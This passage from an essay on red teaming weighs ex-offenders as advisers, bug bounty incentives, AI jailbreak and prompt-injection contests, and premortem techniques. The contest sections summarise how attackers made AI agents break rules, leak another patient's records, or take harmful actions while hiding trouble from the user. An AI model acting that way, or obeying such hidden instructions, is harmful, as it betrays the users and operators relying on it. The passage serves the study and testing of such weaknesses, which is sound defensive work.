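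Nee and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that the burglars searched more efficiently. They rely on the finding that only the burglars spent significantly more time on the bedroom floor than on the ground floor, which compares each group with itself rather than with the others. A direct comparison of the three groups found no significant difference in the time they spent on any floor, and on average each group spent a little under half its time on the bedroom floor.

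The burglars were better at finding things. The most valuable small objects in the house were a ring, a necklace and a passport, kept in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet. Up to 15 of the 56 burglars (27%) found any one of these, compared with 6 of the 55 non-offenders (11%). A sponsor can compare that advantage with the benefit of sending more people. If everyone searches independently, the chance that at least one of four non-offenders finds the ring is 1 − 0.89⁴, or about 37%, which is better than one burglar's 27%. Four burglars would have about a 71% chance.

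The study may somewhat exaggerate the burglars' skill, because the researchers decided who counted as an expert partly by how knowledgeably each prisoner talked during the virtual burglary and the interview after it. A burglar who played clumsily and said little might not have qualified.

### Practice at one crime

A criminal record alone seems to add very little. The other offenders, most of whom had committed violent crimes, did not differ significantly from the non-offenders in how far they walked or what they took, and were slightly less likely to choose an end house. Only 13 of them reported repeated experience of any kind of theft or fraud. In the earlier experiments that Nee and colleagues review, burglars were best at recognising burglary-related details in photographs of houses, followed by other offenders, police officers and then students.

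The sponsor therefore has to match the offence to the threat. Nee and colleagues did not class four prisoners as experienced residential burglars because they had burgled only commercial premises. Burgling an office probably takes different knowledge from burgling a home, so an expert on terraced houses may be no better than the four testers at taking contracts from a sixth-floor records room. Burglars are not complete specialists, however. Of the 51 who talked about their other crimes, only three had committed nothing but burglaries, and many had also stolen in other ways or committed fraud.

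The experiments also tested whether burglars recognise an opportunity in front of them, not whether they can think of an unusual one. Experience doesn't necessarily help with the second task. In the Oklahoma study of car faults, mechanics listed no more causes than students did. Similarly, a burglar who has always gone in through back windows may be no more likely than anyone else to think of using the night cleaners to get in.

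Offenders also felt less comfortable than non-offenders during the virtual burglary, contrary to the expectation that they have fewer qualms. On a scale from 1 (completely comfortable) to 10 (completely uncomfortable), the burglars averaged 5.2 while playing, the other offenders 4.7 and the non-offenders 2.5. Nee and colleagues think the simulation reminded the prisoners of real crimes, for which some expressed remorse, while for everyone else it was a harmless game. A thief who has decided to stop stealing may be more reluctant than a professional tester to take a job under false pretences.

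Offenders may also find it hard to put what they know into words. Burglars describe "half-looking" at houses on the way home, without planning anything. Nee and colleagues argue that practice makes much of this automatic, and that people notice and reveal more when they act out a crime than when they answer questions about it later. A red team should therefore walk an adviser past the building and ask him to talk as he looks, before showing him a floor plan. The testers can note where he pauses and what he ignores, and ask about both afterwards.

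### The offenders who are available

Most offenders whom a sponsor can find are people the police have caught, and the best thieves may not be among them. This may matter less for prolific burglars, because their risk of arrest accumulates. Nee and colleagues cite figures showing that police solve only 13% of burglaries in the United States and 17% in England and Wales. But if each burglary carries an independent 15% chance of arrest, somebody who commits 20 has a 96% chance of being arrested at least once. Prisons should therefore hold a fair selection of ordinary, active burglars. Somebody skilful enough to run only a 2% risk each time, however, has just a 33% chance of arrest over 20 burglaries. A red team that learns from prisoners will tend to underestimate the people it has most reason to worry about.

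Skills also go out of date. The burglars had been in prison for about seven months on average, and houses change little in that time. Software can change completely during a five-year sentence, so much of what a newly released hacker knows may be about systems that are no longer used. Habits of mind, such as checking whether a rule is enforced, probably last longer than particular tricks.

### When the expert invents the crimes

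A sponsor also has to find out whether an adviser's stories are true. Frank Abagnale became a well-known security consultant through his account of his youth, which Steven Spielberg filmed as *Catch Me If You Can*. He said that as a teenager he had posed as an airline pilot, a doctor, a lawyer and a professor, and cashed more than $2 million in bad cheques while the FBI chased him.

According to WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?*, the science writer Alan Logan obtained public records showing that Abagnale was in prison for most of the years in question. Logan found that Abagnale dressed as a pilot for only a few weeks, while pursuing a flight attendant who wanted nothing to do with him. He then moved in with her parents in Louisiana and stole about $1,200 from them using their own cheques. This experience would be more relevant to advising on theft within a household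 than on international bank fraud.

Two newspaper reporters had already contradicted parts of the story in 1978. Abagnale claimed to have defrauded Pan American with $2.5 million in bad cheques, but a spokesman for the airline told one of the reporters that this had never happened and that nobody would forget losing so much. Abagnale answered that the reporters' sources were too embarrassed to admit he had fooled them. By that reasoning, a victim's denial supports the story as well as a confirmation would. Team B reasoned similarly when it treated a lack of evidence for a Soviet weapon as ominous. Abagnale has continued to tell his story, and told WHYY that Logan's book was not worthy of a comment.

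An adviser who exaggerates can mislead a red team. He may persuade a client to spend its budget on stopping spectacular impostors while ordinary cheque thieves go unnoticed, or he may leave out the dull methods that worked for him. A sponsor can check his account against court records, but they can't confirm crimes that the police never solved. Nee and colleagues had the same difficulty, as they could see official records for only 20 of their 56 burglars, and two of those 20 had no burglary conviction. They also assessed what the prisoners knew, and a sponsor can do the same by asking an adviser to demonstrate a method on a practice lock or a test network.

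### Advice without access

The more an offender helps with a test, the more the client has to trust him. A full member of the red team will learn where the contracts are, which alarms fail and when the guards change shifts. To use invented figures, a 1% chance that he later uses this knowledge to steal documents worth £2 million is an expected loss of £20,000, which might be more than the fee for the whole test. A tester with no criminal record could also steal them, so the client should count only the extra risk of using an offender. But the client has little evidence for estimating it, and its insurer may not accept a guess.

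Hiring former offenders can also create legal risks. Rules of engagement protect testers who stay within them, but a guard who catches a convicted burglar during a test may call the police before anyone confirms that the test was authorized. A tester on parole has much more to lose from that mistake than a consultant does.

A client can avoid most of these problems by using offenders as advisers. In the photograph studies and the virtual burglary, prisoners shared what they knew without entering anyone's home. A red team could show an adviser photographs of a similar building, ask how he would get a file out of it, and have its own staff try the most promising ideas. This works for generating ideas and estimating what is worth a thief's time, but less well for attacks that depend on practised manual skill or on improvising when something goes wrong.

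### Hackers with and without a criminal past

Some famous computer criminals later became security testers. Kevin Mitnick, for example, spent about five years in custody in the United States for computer crimes and later ran a company that tested its clients' defences. Such careers don't show that breaking the law makes someone a better tester, because clients hire the former criminals who are good at breaking into systems, and those people might have been just as good if they had learned legally.

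To separate the effect of criminal experience from that of skill, a researcher would first measure everyone's skill on practice systems. Testers with and without a criminal past, but with similar scores, would then attack the same target for the same time under the same rules. If the former criminals found more weaknesses, their criminal experience would have added something. If the two groups did equally well, a sponsor could hire on the practice score and ignore the criminal record. Comparing former criminals with average testers would mix the effects of skill and experience.

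Work on AI shows that people can become highly skilled attackers without a criminal past. The government red teamers who hijacked an AI agent and the researchers who broke the 12 published defences had spent years studying how such systems fail. People in online jailbreaking communities can also practise lawfully, and developers can find the best of them through open contests. But a talented jailbreaker may not know what a fraudster or a terrorist would want from a model, or what either could do with the answer.

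### Different skills in a biological attack exercise

A RAND Corporation study offers a small test of how much each kind of knowledge matters. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) examined whether the AI models of summer 2023 would help terrorists plan a biological attack. They formed 15 cells of three people and gave each a fictional attacker's goals and resources. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours' work per person.

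Twelve "red" cells were each meant to combine a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of AI models. Four of them could use only the internet, and eight also had one of two models. Three more cells, used for later comparisons, all had a model and worked on the third of the study's four scenarios. Two of these, called "crimson" cells, had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or AI. The third, a "black" cell, had members who were skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations.

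Experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for its biology, B, and its operations, O. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two:

V = √(B × O)

This penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. One red cell scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37. An ordinary average would have given 2.88. The table shows the overall scores in the third scenario.

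| Cell | Main experience | AI model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Mixed | None | 3.57 |
| Red | Mixed | A | 2.37 |
| Red | Mixed | B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Operations | A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Operations | B | 1.25 |
| Black | Jailbreaking | B | 5.24 |

Across all four scenarios, the red cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The differences between kinds of cell were much larger. Of the 15 cells, the black cell came first, and the crimson cells came third from last and last. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

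Mouton and colleagues found that jailbreaking skill had not influenced the black cell's score, which is consistent with the chat records. The cell did well on biology mainly because its members read the published research diligently and understood it, and they did not rely on the model for the central part of their operational plan. Their advantage seems to have been general ability or effort, and a criminal record or a reputation for jailbreaking doesn't guarantee either.

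Even the black cell's first place is doubtful. It started late, so only four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by an average of more than 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 would leave the black cell with 4.74, behind a red cell that scored 5.11 in an easier scenario. One cell is also too little evidence of what jailbreakers in general would do. The two crimson cells are slightly better evidence. If all 15 cells had been equally good, the chance of both landing in the bottom three would have been 3 in 105, or about 3%. But both worked on one of the harder scenarios, and neither worked without a model, so the study can't show whether the models helped or hindered them.

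No plan in the study was good enough to carry out. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the experiment's limitations were too serious for its findings to be treated as conclusive. The results are also dated, because the models refused many questions, made mistakes that slowed the cells down, and were far weaker than those of 2026. The variation between cells is more likely to hold for newer models. A developer that tests a new model with one three-person team may learn more about its members than about the model, and would do better to use several teams with different backgrounds.

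Mouton and colleagues accepted that their cells might have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers. People other than criminals could also supply that knowledge. Investigators, insurers and victims know how crimes happen, and people who do ordinary jobs know which precautions their colleagues skip. At the head office, the most useful recruit would probably be somebody who has cleaned offices at night and knows why crews prop doors open, even if they have never stolen anything.

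## Paying for successful attacks

A red team that knows about the night cleaners still needs somebody willing to come back after finding the records room locked. Testers who earn a day rate lose nothing by giving up after one night. The client at the head office could give its four testers a reason to keep trying by promising them £5,000 if they bring out a signed contract.

A bug bounty offers outsiders money for finding security flaws. It can change who takes part, how long they keep trying and what they look for. Software companies can run one fairly safely, because bounty hunters can work from home and report what they find. A company that offered the public money to break into its offices would find it much harder to distinguish bounty hunters from thieves.

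### When hunters give up

Suppose a hunter has a 1 in 200 chance per hour of finding a flaw that pays $20,000. The hunter expects to earn $20,000 / 200, or $100 an hour. After the company fixes the easy flaws, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and expected pay falls to $10 an hour, so most hunters leave. An adversary who values a successful attack at $1 million still expects to gain $500 an hour, and so has good reason to continue.

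In general, people who care only about money keep looking as long as

p × R > c

where p is the chance of success per hour, R is the value of success and c is what they could earn by doing something else for an hour. If c is $50, hunters stop when the chance falls below 1 in 400, but the adversary continues until it falls below 1 in 20,000. Between those two points the bounty is quiet and the system is still worth attacking. At 1 in 2,000, an adversary who works full time for a year, or about 2,000 hours, has a 63% chance of succeeding.

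An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence of safety. At best, it suggests that finding a flaw costs more than about $20,000 of a hunter's time. This would reassure a company whose likely attackers could make $5,000 from a break-in, but not one that guards something worth $1 million.

The comparison leaves out some differences that favour the defender. A criminal risks prison and may struggle to sell what they steal, so success may be worth less than it seems. There may also be hundreds of hunters and only one serious adversary. But when several hunters find the same flaw, only the first one gets paid, as Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good*. If five hunters are all going to find a flaw and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect only a fifth of the reward. An adversary can use the flaw until somebody repairs it, however many other people know about it.

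### What higher rewards buy

A sponsor might respond by offering more money. Sridhar and Ng, one of whom worked for the bounty platform HackerOne, used the platform's records from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. For a typical programme, it was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring in only about 10% to 20% more valid reports.

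Extra reports are expensive at that rate. A company that pays $1,000 for each of 100 reports spends $100,000. If it doubles the reward and receives 120 reports, it spends $240,000, so the 20 extra reports cost $7,000 each.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters are mostly motivated by things other than money, such as reputation or the hope of a job. More than a quarter of HackerOne's hunters were full-time students. In a survey of 1,698 of the platform's top hunters, nearly 25% had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no policy giving legal protection to people who report one.

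The HackerOne estimate counts reports regardless of how serious the flaws were. If a higher reward attracted the same number of reports but about much more dangerous flaws, the elasticity would be zero. Google's records can be used to check whether higher rewards bring in reports of more serious flaws. In July 2024 the company raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the 6 months after it.

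The overall elasticity was 0.21, close to the HackerOne figure. But reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, where an attack could have global impact, rose from 0.33 a month (about 6 in the year and a half before the payment increase) to 3.33 a month (about 20 in the half-year after it). The average payment for one of these flaws rose from $7,417 to $16,626. By the same arithmetic as before, each extra report cost Google about $17,600, hardly more than the new average price.

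The number of new hunters joining each month barely changed, but a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. Experienced hunters found more of the most serious flaws than before, although they found fewer flaws in total. The money seems to have attracted a few very good hunters and changed what people looked for.

The evidence has limits. Google gave its cloud products a separate bounty programme in October 2024, and the publicity may have contributed to the increase. When Wang and colleagues removed the cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in the most serious flaws remained. Google's software also changes constantly, so it may have contained more serious flaws in late 2024.

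Two other Google programmes kept their advertised rewards the same. They received 11% more reports, and their average payment rose by 76%, apparently because hunters found more valuable flaws or wrote better reports. A study that measures price by the average payment is therefore partly measuring what hunters found, so its elasticities are rough. For the most serious flaws, the estimated elasticity was 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.

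### Why reports dry up

Most bounties are busiest soon after they open. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. On average, the number of rewarded flaws per week fell in proportion to

1 / t^0.4

where t is the number of weeks since the launch. By week 10 a programme receives about 40% as many as in week 1, and by week 100 about 16%. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern, and Twitter's stayed almost constant.

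Individual bug hunters have good reason to switch programmes. Maillart and colleagues found that each further flaw in the same programme tends to pay more, but the chance of finding it falls faster than the pay rises. They estimate that expected pay falls in proportion to k^−0.45, where k is the number of flaws the hunter has found there, so expected pay for the tenth flaw is about 35% of that for the first. For hunters who spread their work over many programmes, expected pay rises slightly.

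New hunters keep a programme productive because they bring different skills. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws. They recommend spending money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping hunters who have already done well. But part of this relationship may arise because programmes where flaws are easy to find probably attract more hunters.

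Reports may also fall when other companies launch bounties. In Maillart and colleagues' data, existing programmes received between one and two fewer reports a month for each new programme launched. Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect in a larger dataset that included private programmes. They suspect the earlier result confused cause and effect, because companies may launch bounties when they see others receiving many reports. If new programmes do draw hunters away, a company could receive few reports because a competitor had opened a more generous bounty.

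If a bounty draws few reports, a company can use a measure that doesn't depend on pay to check whether flaws are scarce. The journalist Robert Lemos reported that when outside reports to Google declined, the company's own cluster of bug-finding computers was also finding fewer flaws, even though Google had expanded it to thousands of processor cores. This makes it more likely that flaws of the kind computers can find had become scarcer, but the cluster could not have found weaknesses that only a person would think of.

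Google also tried paying for effort, giving some of its best hunters grants to search its products so that they wouldn't worry about wasting their time, according to eWeek. A grant removes the problem in the worked example, because the hunter earns something even if the chance of finding a flaw is tiny. Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells consulting, objects in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) that selecting hunters and paying them regardless of results differs little from hiring a consultant.

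### Contests against AI models

AI developers more often use contests, which have a closing date and a fixed amount of prize money. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues ran the first large one, HackAPrompt, in 2023 and analysed it in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence, and competitors had to make the model output a set phrase or reveal a secret key instead. They solved nine of the challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input and may have been impossible.

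The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025 used harder targets. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Competitors attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, trying, for example, to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model broke its rules at least once in every kind of task. The attack success rate was therefore 100% when measured by test case, though only about 3% of attempts succeeded.

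Gray Swan's next contest, held in late 2025, dealt only with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in what an agent reads. An attack usually had to both make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of trouble out of the agent's final message to the user. In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

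| Contest | Prize money | Participants | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 in practice | 43,295 (7.7%) |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Indirect prompt injection contest, 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

The success rates can't be compared directly because the tasks and models differed. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. The HackAPrompt figure covers prompts that people tried while practicing. Of the 41,596 prompts they formally submitted, mostly after this practice, 83% worked.

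In the contest on hidden instructions, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final results and Opus in 13. Opus received about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. By the rule of three, 324 failures in an unbroken scenario would put the success rate there below about 0.9% per attempt, so an attacker who kept trying could still succeed.

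Prize money averaged about $86 per participant in each of Gray Swan's two contests and about $13 in HackAPrompt. Most people could have earned more from a day of ordinary work, so they presumably also competed for fun, practice or reputation, as bounty hunters do. In the contest on hidden instructions, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or almost 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. A sponsor who reads that 464 people attacked a system is therefore mostly getting the work of about 50 committed people.

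Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, funded by several developers, for hidden instructions that work against agents as customers use them. In October 2026 Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with what it called the largest prize pool yet.

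### What prizes encourage people to attack

Competitors respond to the scoring rules. In the HackAPrompt competition, they could choose among three models, and the organisers expected most to pick GPT-3, which was the default and had weaker defences than ChatGPT. But they had also doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT and set aside a separate $2,000 prize for the third model, Flan. Competitors tried 276,506 prompts on ChatGPT, 227,801 on Flan and only 55,854 on GPT-3. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the bonus and the prize, although some competitors said Flan was easier to fool.

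The score for a successful attack was

s = d × (100,000 − L)

where d is the difficulty of the challenge from 1 to 10 and L is the length of the prompt in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A 500-token attack on ChatGPT at difficulty 3 scored 2 × 3 × 99,500 = 597,000. Cutting it to 100 tokens raised the score by only 0.4%, but that could decide the ranking among teams that had solved the same challenges. Near the deadline competitors put a lot of effort into shortening their prompts, and some automated part of the work. A criminal whose attack already works has little reason to spend days making it shorter.

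Prizes for the number of successful attacks encourage people to reuse an attack that works. The 2025 agent challenge rewarded total successes and speed, as well as the first success against a target. In the later contest on hidden instructions, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These attacks show that a weakness is widespread, but they are closer to one discovery than to 63. Counting successes can therefore overstate how much participants explored.

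Paying for each successful attack discourages slow attacks. In a hypothetical contest that pays $50 per success, someone who can adapt a known trick to four scenarios an hour earns $200 an hour. A new kind of attack that takes 40 hours to develop would have to earn $8,000 to be equally worthwhile. A hired red team faces the same choice. If the client at the head office pays a bonus for every door its testers get through, they will spend the month on doors, but a bonus for obtaining a signed contract gives them a reason to consider the cleaning firm.

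The rules can also exclude slow attacks. In the contest on hidden instructions, an attacker could plant one piece of text and the agent responded once, so nobody could gain the agent's trust over several exchanges. On the other hand, the organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Competitors also saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not.

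Organisers can direct effort more usefully by paying more for attacks on the hardest targets. Dziemian and colleagues retested a sample of successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus. Developers may therefore learn more from one success against the strongest model than from many against a weak one. Gray Swan also hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so people couldn't choose targets by reputation.

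### Anthropic's two tests of the same idea

Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, a set of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, with an invited group and then with the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get full answers to every question on a forbidden list, and offered to pay for one. The outsiders spent thousands of hours searching, and nobody succeeded completely. In February 2025 the company opened a demonstration to everyone, and within days people had beaten it.

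A larger crowd could explain the difference, because a small group can easily miss a jailbreak that only one person in several hundred would find. The public may also have included people with skills that the invited group lacked.

But the demonstration also had its own prizes, and it divided the task into levels, so competitors could see their progress and build on partial success. Anthropic had revised the filters too, because the first version blocked too many harmless questions. The public was therefore attacking a different system, so the later successes don't prove that the invited hunters had missed a jailbreak that would have worked on the original.

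Anthropic could have distinguished between these explanations by randomly assigning visitors to the old or the new filters, keeping the questions and prizes the same. If people had beaten only the new version, the revision would probably have been to blame. If they had beaten both, the invited test would have been too reassuring, and the company could then have varied the prizes or the levels.

### The missing comparison group

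None of the AI contests had a comparison group of people who attacked the same systems without prizes. Their results show that motivated people can break the models, but not how many of the successes were due to the prize money. People share jailbreaks online for free, and some competitors would probably have taken part just for a place on the leaderboard.

Earlier research suggests that money may not help with every part of the work. When the Oklahoma researchers paid students for ideas about parking, the students did no better than those who received nothing extra. But Google's higher rewards coincided with many more reports of serious flaws. Money may do little to make a person more inventive but still attract better people and lead them to spend longer on hard problems. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many ways.

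An organiser could test whether paying for successful attacks helps by recruiting people with similar scores on a practice task and randomly assigning them to receive no pay, an hourly wage, or a prize for each new kind of attack, with an expected value equal to the wage. All three groups would attack the same models, and the organiser would record how long people worked and how many different attacks they found. If the prize group found more only because it worked longer, a sponsor could get the same result by buying more hours. Developers already buy hours of red teaming. Reflection AI, for example, bought 1,500 hours from two outside companies for its Beam model.

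In the Google study, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the company's own engineers would have found the flaws that outside researchers reported for bounties. If so, the higher rewards got the flaws fixed sooner but did not make the company safer in the long run.

Even without an experiment, a sponsor can learn more from an unclaimed bounty by measuring how hard people tried, for example by paying hunters a small fee to log their hours. If they log 5,000 hours without finding anything, the rule of three puts the chance of success below about 0.06% per hour for people of similar skill using similar methods. An adversary who values success at $1 million could still expect up to $600 an hour, so a company facing such an adversary would need many more hours of unsuccessful searching before the result was reassuring.

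## Structured techniques: what the experiments found

A bonus may persuade a tester to go back to a locked records room, but it does little to help a team that never thought of the night cleaners or ranked them last. Official handbooks recommend structured techniques for those mistakes. The UK Ministry of Defence says the slower techniques can take several hours and work best with a separate red team. All the techniques replace first impressions with set steps, so researchers can compare people who follow the steps with people who don't.

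### Imagining that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the usual form of the premortem. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally not mention for fear of giving offence. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

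The procedure is meant to bring out new ideas. It also keeps the group from dismissing an idea as unlikely, because the leader has already declared that something went wrong.

A third benefit of a premortem is that it gives people an occasion to raise problems and solutions they already know about. In Klein's best example, a team was preparing software for military planners, and one member had said nothing during a long opening meeting. In the premortem he pointed out that part of the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem could help the head office testers in the same way if one of them had cleaned offices and felt awkward about saying so, but it would help much less if none of them knew anything about cleaning.

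### The claim of a 30% gain

Advocates of the premortem often say it improves foresight by 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that people who imagine something has already happened are 30% better able "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

Collins, in *The premortem*, compares that sentence with the study itself. Participants gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) later repeated the claim without "correctly" but still described a gain in ability. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* turns the finding into a claim about predicting the future, "a 30% chance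 of correctly identifying future outcomes".

Even a real gain of 30% would leave most of the problem unsolved. In the Oklahoma parking experiments, the typical student thought of two or three of the 25 good ideas. A 30% gain would raise an average of 2.5 good ideas to 3.25, or from 10% of the total to 13%. If the extra ideas were only variations on the old ones, the student's share would not rise.

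The total number of risks listed can mislead a security team, because a longer list may include fewer security risks. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams that worked with AI agents listed an average of 21.1 risks, 35% more than the 15.6 listed by teams without them. The entire gain came from indirect consequences, since both groups averaged 5.2 immediate ones. But the unaided teams listed more risks to privacy and security. The difference was small, because they averaged only 1.5 such risks.

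A premortem asks people to look back from the future and to treat the failure as certain. The certainty seems to produce the benefit. As Collins describes the 1989 result, people gave more reasons for an event that had definitely happened than for one that might happen. A leader who says "imagine it is next year, and tell me what might have gone wrong" may therefore lose most of the benefit. "The contracts are gone. How did the thief get them?" would be a better opening.

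### Lower confidence and better ideas

Researchers have more often measured what a premortem does to people's confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins summarises, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students each use one of five methods to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

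Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect with a cybersecurity plan. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department warning of a possible security breach and saying they would lose network access unless they changed their passwords within five days. Students who imagined that this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group rather than alone made no significant difference.

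Keysor and colleagues say the procedure led to better ideas, but they report results only for confidence and understanding, and leave analysis of the students' reasons and solutions to future studies. The email looks very much like a phishing email, so a count of the students who noticed this would have been good evidence about whether a premortem helps people think of an adversary.

Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. Suppose a defence has a 60% chance of holding. A premortem that takes 20 points off everyone's estimate moves a manager from 80% to the correct 60%, but a better-informed colleague from 60% to 40%. Team B also overcorrected when it raised official estimates that were no longer too low.

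*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot study, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more than the others to improve their results.

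A client might likewise blame the theft on an exceptionally clever thief instead of on its own contract with the cleaning firm. The session leader can counter this by asking, for each reason given, what the client could have done differently. An outside red team may also be less prone to this error because it would be explaining someone else's failure, while the participants in these experiments were explaining their own.

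The evidence that thinking about failure makes people more realistic may be weaker than it looks. In a 2004 study, students who listed reasons why they might do badly in an exam became less overconfident. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and did not find the effect. Listing reasons is a large part of a premortem, though not all of it.

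The most relevant test compared the quality of the ideas. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop tested whether a premortem finds rare and disastrous risks better than brainstorming does. In Collins's account, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers were randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two techniques and then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unforeseen problems had occurred.

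A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as good. The premortem teams found significantly more good risks, and more of the problems that had surprised the real project.

This is much better evidence than a count of reasons because it includes a comparison with real events, but it comes from one scenario and at most 25 teams. Part of the advantage may also come from working alone first rather than from imagining failure. In Klein's procedure, people write their lists alone before they speak, while brainstorming usually begins with a discussion. In the Oklahoma experiments, the pooled lists of people who had worked alone beat group discussion, though nobody was asked to imagine a disaster. A fairer test would have both groups write alone first and tell only one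 of them that the plan had failed.

*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, came closer to a security problem than the torpedo fuse, which has no opponent trying to make it fail. Their team of six was designing a tablet that libraries would lend to people who had never used a computer, to connect them to a tutor. In about an hour and a half, the team did two premortems, one on using the tablet and one on borrowing and returning it. They listed 30 ways to fail and 33 solutions, 15 of which they said nobody on the team had considered before.

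Several of the failures involved borrowers who acted in bad faith, such as by hiding damage or leaving malicious software on the tablet. In response, the team planned to block new installations and to track and disable missing devices. The session therefore prompted designers to think about people who might abuse their system. But the team judged the novelty of its own ideas, and no comparison group spent the same 90 minutes on an ordinary discussion. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list of possible failures, and that projects with serious hazards also need slower methods.

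### Arguing against the group

Everybody criticises the plan in a premortem, but devil's advocacy gives the job to one person, who studies the plan, presents the strongest case against it and makes the group answer. It mainly targets attacks that a team has thought of but judged unlikely. At the head office, the advocate would have to argue that a thief really would mop floors for weeks.

The flu experiment gives some indirect evidence about this. Students who listed only the plan's drawbacks did roughly what an advocate does, and their confidence fell about half as much as that of students who assumed the plan had failed. A group can answer an objection by saying the problem probably won't arise, but it can't give that answer when told to assume the plan has already failed. The comparison is loose because the experiment had no assigned advocate facing a group that disagreed.

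An assigned devil's advocate also provides less information than a colleague who sincerely objects. Suppose half of a team's plans are bad, and a sincere critic objects to 60% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. When she objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If an advocate's job is to object to every plan, the objection by itself leaves the chance at 50%.

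The advocate's arguments may still be good, but the group has to judge them on their content, and a busy group may not bother. Commanders who received regular warnings from Israel's devil's advocate unit had the same difficulty. A sponsor can recover some of the lost information by asking advocates afterwards how much of their case they believe. Better still, the sponsor can give the role to someone who already has doubts, such as the tester who once cleaned offices.

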